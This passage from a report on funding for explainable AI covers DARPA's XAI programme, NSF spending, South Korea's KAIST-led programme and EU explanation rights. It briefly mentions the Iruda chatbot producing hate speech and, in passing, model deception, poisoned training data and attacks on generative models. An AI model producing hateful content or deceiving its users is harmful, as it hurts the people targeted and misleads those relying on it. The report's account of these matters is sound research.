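Gunning had told applicants to expect between $800,000 and $2 million a year for each developer team. Charles River Analytics announced a contract worth close to $8 million over four years, at the top of that range. According to The Robot Report, $1.4 million of this went to the University of Massachusetts as a subcontractor. Oregon State University announced $6.5 million for eight computer science professors, which later grew to $7.1 million. The psychology work received much less. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) puts the university's share at $808,450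 over four years.

### How do you measure an explanation?

DARPA proposed to measure explanations by their effect on people. Gunning's slides for applicants listed user satisfaction, how well users understood the system and could predict it, how well they did their task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. The slides listed users' ability to find and correct the system's errors as "extra credit".

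Gunning and Aha describe the experiments the teams had to run. Some users would work with the system without explanations, some with full explanations, and some with partial explanations. A control group would use a good ordinary system that could not produce explanations. Comparing users of the same system with and without explanations isolates what the explanations add, and the partial versions show which parts help.

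An invented example shows why DARPA wanted several measures. An analyst reviews 100 recommendations, of which 70 are correct and 30 are false alarms. Without explanations, she accepts 60 of the correct ones and rejects 15 of the false alarms, so she makes 75 correct decisions. If the system adds polished explanations that make every recommendation sound convincing, she accepts all 100 and is right only 70 times. With explanations that expose weak evidence, she might accept 65 correct recommendations and only 5 false alarms, and be right 90 times. She may well rate the polished explanations highly, so a satisfaction survey alone could favour them even though they led to the fewest correct decisions.

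DARPA's plan included a safeguard against attractive but useless pictures, but a weaker one against useful explanations that were untrue. None of the main measures directly checked whether an explanation matched what happened inside the model. The closest was asking users to predict the system's behaviour, because a false explanation should lead to bad predictions. But a user might predict well from a simple explanation that has little to do with the model's computation.

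### Looking for bugs at Oregon State

Oregon State's team built tools for people who test an AI system before anyone relies on it. The team tried the tools on an agent that learned to play a custom-built strategy game. Such an agent makes thousands of decisions, far too many for a tester to check one by one. Gunning and Aha describe an interface that let the tester browse the decisions and see them explained in pictures and words. The team based its design on a theory of how people search for information, so that testers could quickly find the decisions worth examining.

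*Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (Frandzel, 2022) describes a study in which participants used new tools from a team led by Alan Fern to evaluate an advanced AI system's decision-making and find flaws in its reasoning. They found some, and they found markedly more when the investigators told them to use the tools in a more structured and rigorous way. Fern said this was a bit of a surprise and that good tools were "only part of the story".

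This result is more useful than a high satisfaction score because people can fail at finding a bug. But it comes from comparing two ways of using the tools, so it shows the value of a good procedure but not how much the explanations themselves helped. To measure that, the investigators would need testers who followed the same procedure without the explanations, as in DARPA's standard design.

The study also suggests that a funder who pays only for better pictures might miss the improvement available from instructions, which cost very little compared with a $7.1 million contract.

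### What worked, and what DARPA gave up

The retrospective is the funder's own assessment. Gunning created the programme, Matt Turek took it over in 2019, and Eric Vorm led the evaluation. But the retrospective describes the programme's failures fairly frankly, and an agency has little reason to invent them.

DARPA's psychology team was supposed to deliver a computer model of explanation that could predict how well an explanation would work, and then check its predictions against the developers' results. Such a model would have saved a great deal of testing on people. Gunning and colleagues call this goal "a bridge too far". The team instead produced a descriptive model of how an explanation changes a user's understanding, then performance and finally trust. Experimenters can use it to decide what to measure, but not to forecast the result.

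The documents show that the plans became less ambitious over time. The schedule in the 2016 call included delivery of a "computational model", while the schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019 listed a "theoretical model". In its March 2019 budget request, however, DARPA still promised to refine the computational model and show that its predictions were improving.

DARPA also dropped the common test problems planned for the programme's last 30 months. Gunning and colleagues explain that it became more valuable to explore many approaches across many subjects. Their explanation has some merit, since a simulated drone and a system that answers questions about films have little in common. In the final year, the Naval Research Laboratory scored the design of each team's user study, including its task, choice of users and analysis, regardless of what the study found.

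That probably improved the experiments. But without shared problems, the results gave DARPA little basis for ranking the eleven approaches, or for telling whether a heat map helped an analyst more than a well-chosen example. Comparing the approaches was the part of the plan most likely to show that some popular method didn't work.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided some 1,900 of them through the experiments, for example in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, worked through the studies alone, many presumably on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. This is a good way to get large samples, but few such participants are likely to be intelligence analysts or drone operators.

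Gunning and colleagues also report evidence against the trade-off DARPA had initially assumed. Training a system to produce explanations sometimes made it more accurate, apparently because the explanations gave it extra information to learn from. They add that this may not always hold.

They also found a result from Berkeley intriguing. Users trusted a system more if it could take advice from them, beyond the effect of its explanations. DARPA's stated goal, though, was appropriate trust, and an increase in trust meets that goal only if the system deserves it.

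At the end of the programme, the teams' software went into a toolkit called XAITK. In its call, DARPA had hoped for an open "plug-and-play" architecture in which developers could swap one team's component for another's. Gunning and colleagues describe a more modest result, a public website that collects the programme's code, papers, reports and lessons, which outside researchers could reuse.

### What the focus on users brought in and left out

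DARPA's clearest effect on the research was to put computer scientists and specialists in human behaviour on the same teams. Gunning told applicants that each developer team should include a machine learning group and a group that studies how people use computers. Gunning and colleagues count the resulting psychological experiments among the programme's most distinctive contributions, and remark that researchers often need a push to work outside their own field. This is consistent with the money having changed what researchers did. The evidence is weaker for Oregon State, where Burnett and Wong had already tested explanation interfaces on users before DARPA's call for proposals.

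DARPA wanted explanations for end users rather than for the people who build and study models. In the call, it acknowledged interesting problems in visual analytics, the study of interactive displays for exploring data, but it was most interested in work for end users. The teams produced many saliency maps, and Raytheon BBN's team used GradCAM, one of the heat-map methods that passed the Google team's scrambling test. DARPA wanted to know whether such maps helped somebody do a job, which counts against the charge that funders wanted pictures for their own sake.

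The person who needs an explanation also isn't always the end user. When Ann is refused a loan, the user is the bank employee who relies on the credit model. Ann doesn't use the model, but she wants to know whether the refusal was fair and what she could change. An explanation that makes the employee more efficient may not tell her those things.

Research on mechanisms could get DARPA funding if it led to something a user could understand. Charles River's team looked inside trained networks for concepts that people had defined, then added or removed those concepts and recorded how the output changed. This was in effect an intervention test, and the team then turned the results into a story for the user. DARPA therefore paid for some causal work on model internals, but a team that did only the causal work would have been missing half of the prototype.

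The programme gave little attention to harmful behaviour by the models themselves. The retrospective mentions an interactive tool for inspecting deliberately poisoned training data, which comes close to safety-relevant work. Otherwise the typical danger was an unintended error that the user failed to notice. Gunning and colleagues looked back on the fears of 2015 and concluded in 2021 that the "AI apocalypse" had faded into "a distant curiosity", and a funder with that view had no reason to ask whether a model might deceive its users.

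DARPA also funded a different kind of safety work through Assured Autonomy, a separate programme that its 2018 budget book described as "an outgrowth" of the explainable AI programme. Assured Autonomy aimed to provide mathematical guarantees that a system which learns will stay within safe limits, along with monitors to detect when conditions no longer match its training. According to the 2019 budget book, it was to receive $58.8 million over fiscal years 2018 to 2020, nearly as much as the $62.3 million for explainable AI. The explainable AI contracts alone therefore understate how much DARPA spent on making AI safer. But the explainable AI budget mostly paid for explanations and the Assured Autonomy budget for guarantees, and neither programme made it a priority to use a model's internals to find out whether it would behave badly.

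DARPA's approach also spread abroad, and South Korea's national programme reused some of its wording.

### How much did the National Science Foundation spend?

The Federation of American Scientists tried to estimate how much of the National Science Foundation's AI money went to interpretability in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. Its policy group searched the awards of the computing directorate, which funds most of the foundation's AI research, for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", and found about 1,000 awards a year. The group drew 100 at random from each year, read the 500 titles and abstracts, removed those that weren't about AI and sorted the rest by their main aim.

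It estimates that about 2% of the directorate's AI money went to projects mainly about interpretability, with no substantial growth over the five years. About 6% went to robustness and about 2% to fairness. The robustness category covers research to make AI systems reliable in unfamiliar situations or against deliberate attack, and the group also counted safety in it.

These percentages rest on very few grants. If 300 of the 500 sampled grants were about AI, and all were the same size, 2% would be six grants. A standard calculation, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of about 0.9% to 4.3% for the true share. So the foundation might have spent as little as half or as much as twice the estimated share on interpretability.

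A single year's sample reveals little about the share of AI grants that went to interpretability. If the true share was 2%, a sample of 60 AI grants would have a 0.98 to the 60th power, or about 30%, chance of containing no interpretability grants. If the foundation had doubled the share to 4%, a year's sample would still contain only two or three on average. The lack of visible growth is therefore weak evidence that the share did not grow.

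Real grants also differ in size, which makes the estimate less reliable. If the 60 grants in one year's sample totaled $30 million, a single interpretability grant of $600,000 would account for the entire 2%. If that grant had been $3 million instead, the estimate would have been close to 10%.

The gap between robustness and interpretability is more certain than either percentage. In the same hypothetical sample of equal-sized grants, robustness would have 18 grants (6%) and interpretability would have 6. If the foundation had funded the two equally often, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Real grants differ in size, which weakens this evidence somewhat.

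The sorting would be subjective even with a larger sample. The group assigned each grant's money to one main aim, so a project to make a model both more accurate and easier to interpret could be counted under "capabilities", the group's label for work that makes AI better at tasks. When the group also counted secondary aims, the share of money for interpretability, robustness, fairness or privacy projects rose from between 10% and 15% to about 18%. But the group defined interpretability broadly. Its example was a project to find which features of a résumé raise its score in a ranking program, which needs no access to the program's internals.

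If the uncertain 2% estimate held for all of the nearly $800 million a year the foundation was spending on AI research, interpretability would have received about $16 million a year, a little less than DARPA put into its one programme in 2018. But the foundation spread its money over many small projects, and the researchers largely chose their own aims. DARPA required researchers to build a prototype, write monthly reports and satisfy an evaluator, so a dollar from DARPA probably had more influence on what people studied.

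### Two themed programmes with outside partners

The National Science Foundation also ran a few programmes on particular aspects of trustworthy AI, two of them with money from outside government. Amazon helped fund Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, and Open Philanthropy, which had contributed to Distill's prize, helped fund Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that programmes of this kind receive around $20 million a year, or about 2.5% of the National Science Foundation's spending on AI research.

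Each theme suited its partner's interests. Amazon develops and sells AI systems, and unfair decisions by them could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Open Philanthropy had made risks from advanced AI one of its causes. This fit doesn't prove that either partner steered the research to serve itself, since the NSF had its own reasons to care about fairness and safety. A partner can have the most influence when it helps to write the call for proposals or choose the winners, so the records of those decisions are the ones to check.

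Researchers in either programme could use interpretability as a method, for instance to find out whether a model relies on race, but it was not the main subject of either. The foundation later supported tools for this work more directly through the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets academics examine the internals of large models.

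## South Korea's national explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2026

South Korea started its explainable AI programme in July 2017, two months after DARPA's teams began work. The Ministry of Science and ICT paid for it, and the computer scientist Jaesik Choi has led the main project ever since. The first phase ran until December 2021. It began at UNIST, a science and technology university in Ulsan, and moved to KAIST in January 2020, a few months after Choi did. The second phase began in April 2022 and ends in December 2026.

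According to R&D World's *UNIST Embarks on Developing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Choi's team originally planned to build AI systems that explain decisions based on real-world data, for fields such as medical diagnosis and financial trading. Its partners were Severance Hospital, KAIST, Korea University and the company AItrics. The programme was partly industrial policy from the start, as the city of Ulsan also contributed, hoping that better forecasts of raw material prices would help local firms such as Hyundai Heavy Industries and SK Energy.

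### What each sum covers

Published figures for the programme range from 13 to 45 billion won because they count different things.

| Sum (won) | Years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 2017–2021 | State money for Choi's first project |
| 15.4 billion | 2017–2021 | The same project, apparently including Ulsan's 400 million |
| 18.47 billion | 2017–2021 | All state-funded explainability research, by the government's count |
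| 13 billion | 2022–2026 | Choi's second project, the Plug and Play platform |
| 45 billion | 2022–2026 | The government's planned total for explainability research |

The 15 billion and Ulsan's 400 million come from R&D World, and their sum matches the amount listed for the first project in Choi's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). The 13 billion comes from a KAIST announcement. The 18.47 and 45 billion come from the South Korean government's *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021), a strategy for trustworthy AI. The 45 billion was planned spending that had passed a feasibility review. It presumably includes the 13 billion for the platform, which would leave 32 billion for other projects.

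Choi's 2025 slides, *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also give the total as 45 billion won and convert it to $32.6 million. At that rate, the platform project is worth about $9.4 million, not much more than DARPA's contract with Charles River Analytics. Spread over five years, the 45 billion won comes to 9 billion a year, about 0.7% of the 1.32 trillion won that The Korea Times' *IITP kicks off 2025 ICT R&D projects for AI, digital transformation* (2025) reports as one year's national budget for information technology research.

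Explainability received most of the government's money for making AI trustworthy. In 2021 the government counted 29.5 billion won of current research in this area: about 18.5 billion for explainability, 6 billion for robustness and 5 billion for fairness. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the National Science Foundation spent three times as much on robustness as on interpretability. The two counts use different categories, but a lot of research would have to be mislabelled to explain a gap that large.

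### DARPA's wording, and a change of subject

Choi's *Welcome to XAIC* gives the KAIST centre's goal as letting users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" a new generation of AI systems. This sentence comes almost word for word from the 2016 call for proposals by the US agency DARPA. The most visible difference is a typing error in the KAIST version, which has "and users" instead of "end users".

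Choi was openly in contact with the American programme. In February 2019 Choi spoke about Korean research at a meeting of DARPA's lead researchers in Berkeley. The same year Choi, DARPA's David Gunning and four others published "XAI—Explainable artificial intelligence" in Science Robotics. Choi's 2022 talk, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Connect AI and Human*, presented DARPA's view of AI alongside the European Union's data protection law and its right to an explanation.

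The Korean funding may have changed its recipient's research more than DARPA's did, since many of DARPA's winners already worked on explanation. Choi's publications from before July 2017 cover probability models, time series, robots and electricity use, and no title mentions explaining or interpreting a neural network. After the call, such titles appear every year from 2020 to 2024. The change could have other causes, since one of Choi's earlier projects, the Automatic Statistician, belonged to a line of work on readable models of data, and many researchers without a Korean grant took up explanation in the same years.

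### Problems from hospitals, banks and steelworks

Under the first phase's plan, medical and financial partners provided data and judged whether the explanations were usable. Companies that hoped to take over the technology told the centre what they needed. Choi reports 11 industrial projects from that phase.

Choi's grant list shows what companies wanted explained. The steelmaker POSCO paid for work on controlling the ventilation of a blast furnace. Samsung Electronics paid for explainable speech recognition, and Hyundai Motor for explanations of energy predictions. Samsung also funded a project on sources of contamination in semiconductor production, though its title doesn't mention explanation. Hana Bank wanted a visual display of why a model predicted that a corporate borrower would fall behind on a loan. Song reports in *IBK Industrial Bank, Full-Scale Introduction of 'Explainable AI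 Technology' in Finance* that another bank, IBK, worked with the centre for about eight months on a package that could explain to sales staff the bank's existing model for corporate customers.

These companies paid little. The seven company grants with "explainable" in their titles total 766 million won, less than 3% of what Choi's two state projects received. Companies probably had more influence through data, problems and jobs than through their grants. Two of Choi's doctoral students wrote theses on explaining neural networks and took their first jobs at LG AI Research and Samsung's research institute SAIT. Since January 2019, Choi has also been chief executive of INEEJI, which sells AI for industrial processes.

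Most of the bank projects helped the bank's own staff, but Shinhan Bank and Korea University tried to help people who were refused loans. Their system, described in Lee, *Shinhan Bank "AI Now Explains How to Improve Your Credit Rating"*, might tell an applicant like Ann that she would get the loan if her average monthly income rose by more than 20%. This is closer to what she needs than a ranked list of features. The project seems to have been the bank's own rather than part of the state programme.

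In medicine, Choi's group worked with Seoul National University Bundang Hospital on a model that warns of acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead and gives its reasons. Choi's slides compare it with 11 people:

| Who predicted | Share of real cases caught | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | 71% | 38% |
| 4 physicians | 77% | 28% |
| 2 specialists | 32% | 47% |
| 5 medical students | 60% | 33% |

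The model predicted well, but that result doesn't measure the quality of its explanations. Besides the usual ranking of features by importance, the system gives a reason, such as that creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, matters because its value is abnormal. A doctor can use that explanation immediately, but it describes the patient's blood test, and the model may have relied on creatinine for some other reason.

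### Why KakaoBank wanted faster explanations

KakaoBank, an internet bank, needed good explanations faster than it could calculate them. A bank may need to screen a loan or flag a suspicious transaction immediately, and regulators increasingly want it to show its reasons. AlphaGalileo's *KAIST-KakaoBank Speeds Up 'Explainable AI' by 11 Times* describes the solution that the bank and Choi's group presented in November 2025.

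To find how much Ann's age contributed to her score, a method like SHAP has to estimate the score without her age. It can substitute the ages of other people, whose records serve as "baselines", and average the results. An accurate explanation may need hundreds or thousands of baselines, and for each one the software has to rerun the credit model with many combinations of Ann's details.

The KAIST and KakaoBank researchers noticed that many baselines add almost nothing new. In a table with a column for each baseline and a row for each combination of Ann's details, column C might always be halfway between columns A and B. The average of all three would then equal the average of A and B, so the bank could skip C and get the same explanation with a third less work. A table with many such predictable columns is called low-rank.

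Their method, ABSQR, uses this in two stages:

1. It finds the few baselines that best preserve the information in the whole table, using two standard tools of linear algebra, singular value decomposition and rank-revealing QR. The choice involves no random sampling.
2. It stores the weight that each chosen baseline should have. When a new case arrives, it searches groups of similar cases and reuses their weights, so it doesn't have to work everything out again.

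On standard datasets from areas such as finance and marketing, ABSQR was 8.5 times faster on average than using every baseline. The elevenfold speed-up in the headline was the best result. ABSQR kept at most 93.5% of the slower method's accuracy. These tests measure how well the fast explanation reproduces the slow one. If the slow one is misleading, for instance because the lender has grouped ages in a convenient way, a fast explanation that reproduces it will be misleading too.

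KakaoBank gave a grant of 90 million won for the work, which the state's Plug and Play project also supported. The grant was less than 1% of that project's budget, yet the research addressed the bank's problem. This looks like a cheap way for a company to direct publicly funded researchers.

### The Plug and Play platform

In its 2021 strategy, the government called for technology that could add explanations to an AI system whose developers had not planned for them. It wanted users to be able to plug the technology in without special effort, and wanted it to produce reports or hold a dialogue as well as give simple grounds for a decision. The strategy's example was an AI insurance adjuster that works out who was to blame for an accident and writes a report with clear reasons.

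KAIST has released the resulting software for anyone to use. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PnPXAI*, explain what happens when a user supplies a trained model and some data:

1. The software detects the model type. It traces the model's operations to see whether it contains, for example, convolutions, which scan an image for local patterns, or the transformer layers found in language models.
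2. It recommends methods by looking up which ones suit both the model and the data. GradCAM needs convolutions, while SHAP works with almost anything.
3. It runs the methods and scores their explanations. The three criteria are correctness (does the explanation match the model's behaviour?), continuity (do similar inputs get similar explanations?) and compactness (is it short?).
4. It tries different settings for each method and keeps those with the best scores.
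5. It ranks the explanations according to the criteria the user cares about most, and displays them as heat maps or lists of features with their scores.

Scoring the maps is better than choosing the one that looks best, and Kim and colleagues cite the Google team's tests of saliency maps as a reason not to rely on human judgement. But one map will rank highest even if all of them are poor. The platform also still offers Guided GradCAM, which failed those tests.

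In one demonstration, Kim and colleagues trained a network to spot liver tumours in CT scans. The platform recommended 14 explanation methods, and adjusting their settings generally moved more of the heat map's highlighting onto the liver. They counted highlighting on healthy liver as correct too, reasoning that the network might use the organ's shape. This standard is generous for a tumour detector, and it assumes that the network uses the liver at all. If the network had learned to recognise, say, a mark left by one hospital's scanner, an accurate heat map would score badly.

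Choi asks in the slides whether non-experts could use such a platform easily. The user survey doesn't show whether they could, because its 31 participants were AI developers and researchers, 27 of whom had already used explanation methods. They rated their satisfaction with the four main functions at about 4 out of 5. Nobody measured whether the explanations helped them make better decisions, which DARPA's experiments were designed to measure. Among the experienced users, 70% said that explanations were hard to trust.

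The software that Kim and colleagues describe is also narrower than the government's original idea. It produces heat maps and feature scores rather than accident reports or conversations. Three years into the project, they left explanations for generative language models to future work.

### What the centre reported

For the first phase, Choi lists 87 papers at leading AI conferences, 45 in leading journals, 44 open-source projects and 37 patents, of which two were registered. By 2025 the totals were 106 conference papers, 54 journal papers and 51 patent applications, though it is unclear whether these include the first-phase output. The centre also reported software releases and tutorials.

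These figures show that the group was productive, but not whether its work helped users. A patent on a misleading explanation method would count as much as a patent on a good one. DARPA's retrospective at least reported how many people had taken part in its user studies.

Choi also counts an international standard for explainable AI among the programme's achievements, and calls it the first in the field. South Korea proposed the standard at an online meeting in October 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Han Leads International Discussions on AI Data and Machine Learning Standards*. Jaeho Lee's proposal, numbered ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers the aims and methods of explaining machine learning models. If companies and regulators adopt it, it could influence what counts as an explanation long after the programme's grants end.

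### A circuit method, announced as a visualization

The group's most mechanistic work looks for circuits, which are sets of connected neurons that together represent something such as a flag or a clock. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start with one image and find the neurons whose response to it is in the top 1% across all images. They then use two scores to trace connections from each of these neurons to the next layer.

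The first is the neuron sensitivity score. Kwon and colleagues set one neuron to zero and measure how far the activity of each neuron in the next layer falls. They ignore any increases and divide each fall by the total. If three neurons fall by 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Two neurons can be strongly connected even if they respond to unrelated things. The semantic flow score is meant to detect such cases. Kwon and colleagues take the images that most activate the first neuron and count how many are also among those that most activate the second. If 7 out of 10 are, the score is 0.7.

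Two neurons belong to the same circuit only if both scores are high enough. The method then repeats the search from each newly added neuron until it finds no more connections. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits, including ones that Kwon and colleagues labelled as sky, flags and a clock.

They then ran an intervention test on 100 random images. In ResNet50, a common image network, switching off the neurons in the circuits cut the average output score from 17.2 to 6.4. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 15.7, or at 16.1 when the random neurons all came from outside the circuits. So the circuits contain neurons that matter a great deal to the network's answer. The comparison is a little unfair because the method deliberately picks very active neurons, while many of the random ones may have been almost inactive already. A better control would have used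 equally active neurons from outside the circuits.

The test also doesn't show that the "flag" circuit represents flags, because it switched off all of an image's circuits together. A single example comes closer to showing what individual circuits represent. The network had mistaken a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit that seemed to represent soccer balls raised the score for the correct breed, and so did amplifying one that seemed to represent the dog.

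The Asia Business Daily's *Reading AI's Thoughts* reported KAIST's announcement under a headline about visualizing AI's decisions. The article mentioned the intervention test but treated it as direct proof that each circuit recognises its concept. Anyone who judged the research by its publicity would think it mainly produced attractive pictures and would overlook the test, which is more valuable.

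The Plug and Play grant helped pay for this work, and the paper's acknowledgements also name two other state grants for AI research and a defence grant. A programme meant to give users explanations therefore also supported research on mechanisms, but with four grants involved, it is impossible to tell which one made the work possible. The only misbehaviour the paper investigates is the misidentification of a dog, so the work isn't safety-relevant by the standard used here.

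### New laws, and what comes after 2026

The 2021 strategy was partly a response to Iruda, a chatbot whose maker withdrew it about a month after launch because of problems including hate speech about sexual minorities. This harmful behaviour helped bring about the 45 billion won plan, but the platform that followed mostly explains classifications and predictions.

The government also planned to make companies tell people before using high-risk AI on them. It put off deciding whether people should have a general right to demand an explanation from such systems, though it was already preparing similar rights in privacy law for automated decisions.

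The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes explanation a more general duty. According to the OECD, the country's rules set transparency, safety and accountability obligations for high-risk and generative AI. Article 34 of the Act requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI to plan how they will explain its results and the main criteria behind them, as far as that is technically possible. This should create customers for tools like the Plug and Play platform. It probably won't change the research much, because companies can comply using methods they already have and don't have to prove that their explanations are true.

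The government planned to open an AI safety institute in November 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute could create a different kind of demand for interpretability research, since access to models' internals might help in testing them for dangerous behaviour. Its effect on university interpretability research is hard to see so far.

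KakaoBank had recently been paying for work on faster explanations, but its interests have already moved. In 2026 it presented research on detecting attacks that make generative models produce harmful content, and a joint project with KAIST proposed a standard for evaluating AI safety, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KakaoBank Achieves Consecutive Successes in Financial AI Research*.

No direct successor to the explainable AI programme has emerged. Edaily reports that the ministry is funding a programme from 2026 to 2031 to build mathematics and physics into AI models, with KAIST in one of its four projects. Choi's group at KAIST also has a defence project that looks for bugs inside neural networks and a project called AI Guardians, which aims to make AI robust, controllable and unbiased. Choi ended a 2025 talk by asking whether researchers could find, control and correct the parts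 of a language model that behave badly. Choi's example was producing artifacts, the visible or audible glitches that the group had already learned to correct in image and speech models.

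## Europe: explanation as a legal right and a research subject, 2018 to 2026

South Korea funded research on explanations for years before it required companies to provide them, whereas the European Union began with legal rights. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gave people rights against automated decisions, and lawyers soon disagreed over whether these included a right to an explanation. The AI Act of 2024 added an explicit right to an explanation. Neither law pays for research, but both gave applicants a good reason to request funding, and European funders accepted it.

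### Did the GDPR create a right to explanation?

The GDPR uses the word "explanation" in connection with automated decisions only in recital 71, which can help courts interpret the law but isn't binding by itself. Among the binding articles, Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone and lets that person contest them. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

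Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the General Data Protection Regulation would in effect let people demand an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), pointing out that the legislators had mentioned explanation in a recital but left it out of Article 22. They also read Article 15 as covering only how a system works in general, which a company could describe before making any decision. On that reading, a rejected loan applicant could learn that the bank scores people on income and debt, but not why it refused her. Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can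 use it, for instance to contest the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU largely settled the argument in a case about an Austrian phone contract worth 10 euros a month. A mobile operator had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet, which would not properly explain it. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the ruling, says that the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was taken. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information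 to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The words "actually applied" matter for research because a company would find it hard to defend a plausible explanation that has little connection to the model's computation. But the customer has no way of checking the explanation, and the Court did not prescribe a technical test.

An earlier ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA had extended these rights to more people. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court treated the bureau's score itself as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it, even if a human makes the final decision.

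### What the AI Act adds

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the text of the newer right. It covers decisions that someone makes on the basis of a "high-risk" AI system's output, so the bank can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on the refusal. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

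| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Those made by software alone, including a score that a lender draws strongly on | Those based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if they seriously affect someone |
| Who has to explain? | The organisation in charge of the personal data | The organisation using the AI system |
| What must it explain? | Which personal data it used, and how | The system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

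Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. It would add most for Ann if the bank's staff made the decision with some help from a model.

Ann may have to wait for an explanation under Article 86. The article's starting date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter that classifies systems such as credit models as high-risk will apply to them from 2 December 2027. The amendment doesn't postpone Article 86 by name, so the right seems to exist already, but the classification it depends on does not yet apply. The Act also exempts high-risk systems in use before that date unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps its old credit model might therefore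 not have to give Ann an explanation under Article 86 for years, though the GDPR would still protect her.

The GDPR is under revision. The Commission proposed changes to data protection as part of a plan to simplify the EU's digital rules, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The campaign group EDRi thought one of the changes would weaken Article 22, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft circulating among member states left that change out. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the European Parliament still has to agree to any change.

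### A grant that began with a credit card

The computer scientist Fosca Giannotti won 2.5 million euros over five years from the European Research Council (ERC), as KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti* announced. The ERC chooses among researchers' proposals without setting topics, so the research question came from Giannotti rather than from officials in Brussels.

Giannotti's summary in *Justifying AI decision making*, published on CORDIS, the EU's research database, opens with a story about a wealthy friend whose bank offered him a credit card with a very low limit. The teller couldn't explain why. The friend took the question up to the bank's executives and found that an algorithm had lowered his credit score because the previous owner of his house had bad credit.

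Giannotti proposed to find a language for explanations based on logical rules, work out the rule behind a single decision, and merge many such rules into a simple account of the whole model. The plan also included research on cause and effect, a platform for comparing explanation methods, and case studies, mainly in health and fraud detection. A legal and ethical part would address the GDPR's "right of explanation provisions", whose existence was still disputed.

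### One rule and one way out for Ann

The project's central method is LORE, short for Local Rule-based Explainer. It assumes that a model may be complicated overall but fairly simple in the neighbourhood of one applicant. Suppose that Ann earns 24,000 euros a year and owes 9,000, and that the bank's model refuses her. LORE would explain the refusal like this:

1. It invents several hundred applicants who resemble Ann. A genetic algorithm starts with copies of her, alters and recombines their details at random, and keeps the most useful results. It looks for similar people whom the model refuses and similar people whom it approves, so that the sample includes both sides of the boundary.
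2. It gets the bank's model to decide on each invented applicant.
3. It trains a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, to imitate those decisions.
4. It follows Ann's answers down the tree to find the rule that applies to her. Then it looks for branches that end in approval and would require the fewest changes.

In this invented case, the factual explanation might be the rule that applicants with income below 28,000 and debts above 5,000 are refused. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would lead the tree to approve Ann, such as having debts of 5,000 or less with everything else the same. The same method could also give her an income target. It needs constraints, since she could not act on advice to become older.

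This is very close to the kind of information that the Court suggested in 2025.

The tree only imitates the model. Even if it agrees with the model on 95% of the invented applicants, it could be wrong about Ann, who might pay off 4,000 euros of debt and be refused again. The bank can easily check this by changing the debt in her application and running the model again. The "why" half of the explanation is much harder to check, because several different rules might fit the same decisions, and a different set of invented applicants might produce a different tree.

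LORE works without access to the model's internals. It needs only permission to send queries, so a regulator or outside auditor can use it even if the bank won't give them anything more. But it can miss the reason a person most wants to know. In the case of Giannotti's friend, the bank's model might have received a single risk score for each address. LORE could then show that a better address score would have raised his limit, but he would still have had to ask the executives to learn that the score was bad because of somebody else's debts.

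### What the 2.5 million euros produced

The final report, CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, covers the grant up to September 2025. It groups the methods into four families:

- Rules and counterfactuals, based on LORE. Later versions merge rules from many cases or turn them into ordinary sentences.
- Explanations by example, which show a user similar images or time series that the model would classify the same way or differently.
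- Explanations that use medical knowledge. Doctor XAI uses a structured vocabulary of medical terms to explain predictions from a patient's history.
- Explanations of whole models. ILLUME learns one simplified stand-in for a model and uses it to produce explanations of individual cases.

The team also published a software library and tested explanations with more than 200 health professionals. The study measured how much people rely on advice using a judge-advisor design, in which a person makes a judgement, sees advice and can then revise the judgement. Like DARPA, the team wanted people's reliance on the system to match how good it is, which the report calls "calibrated trust".

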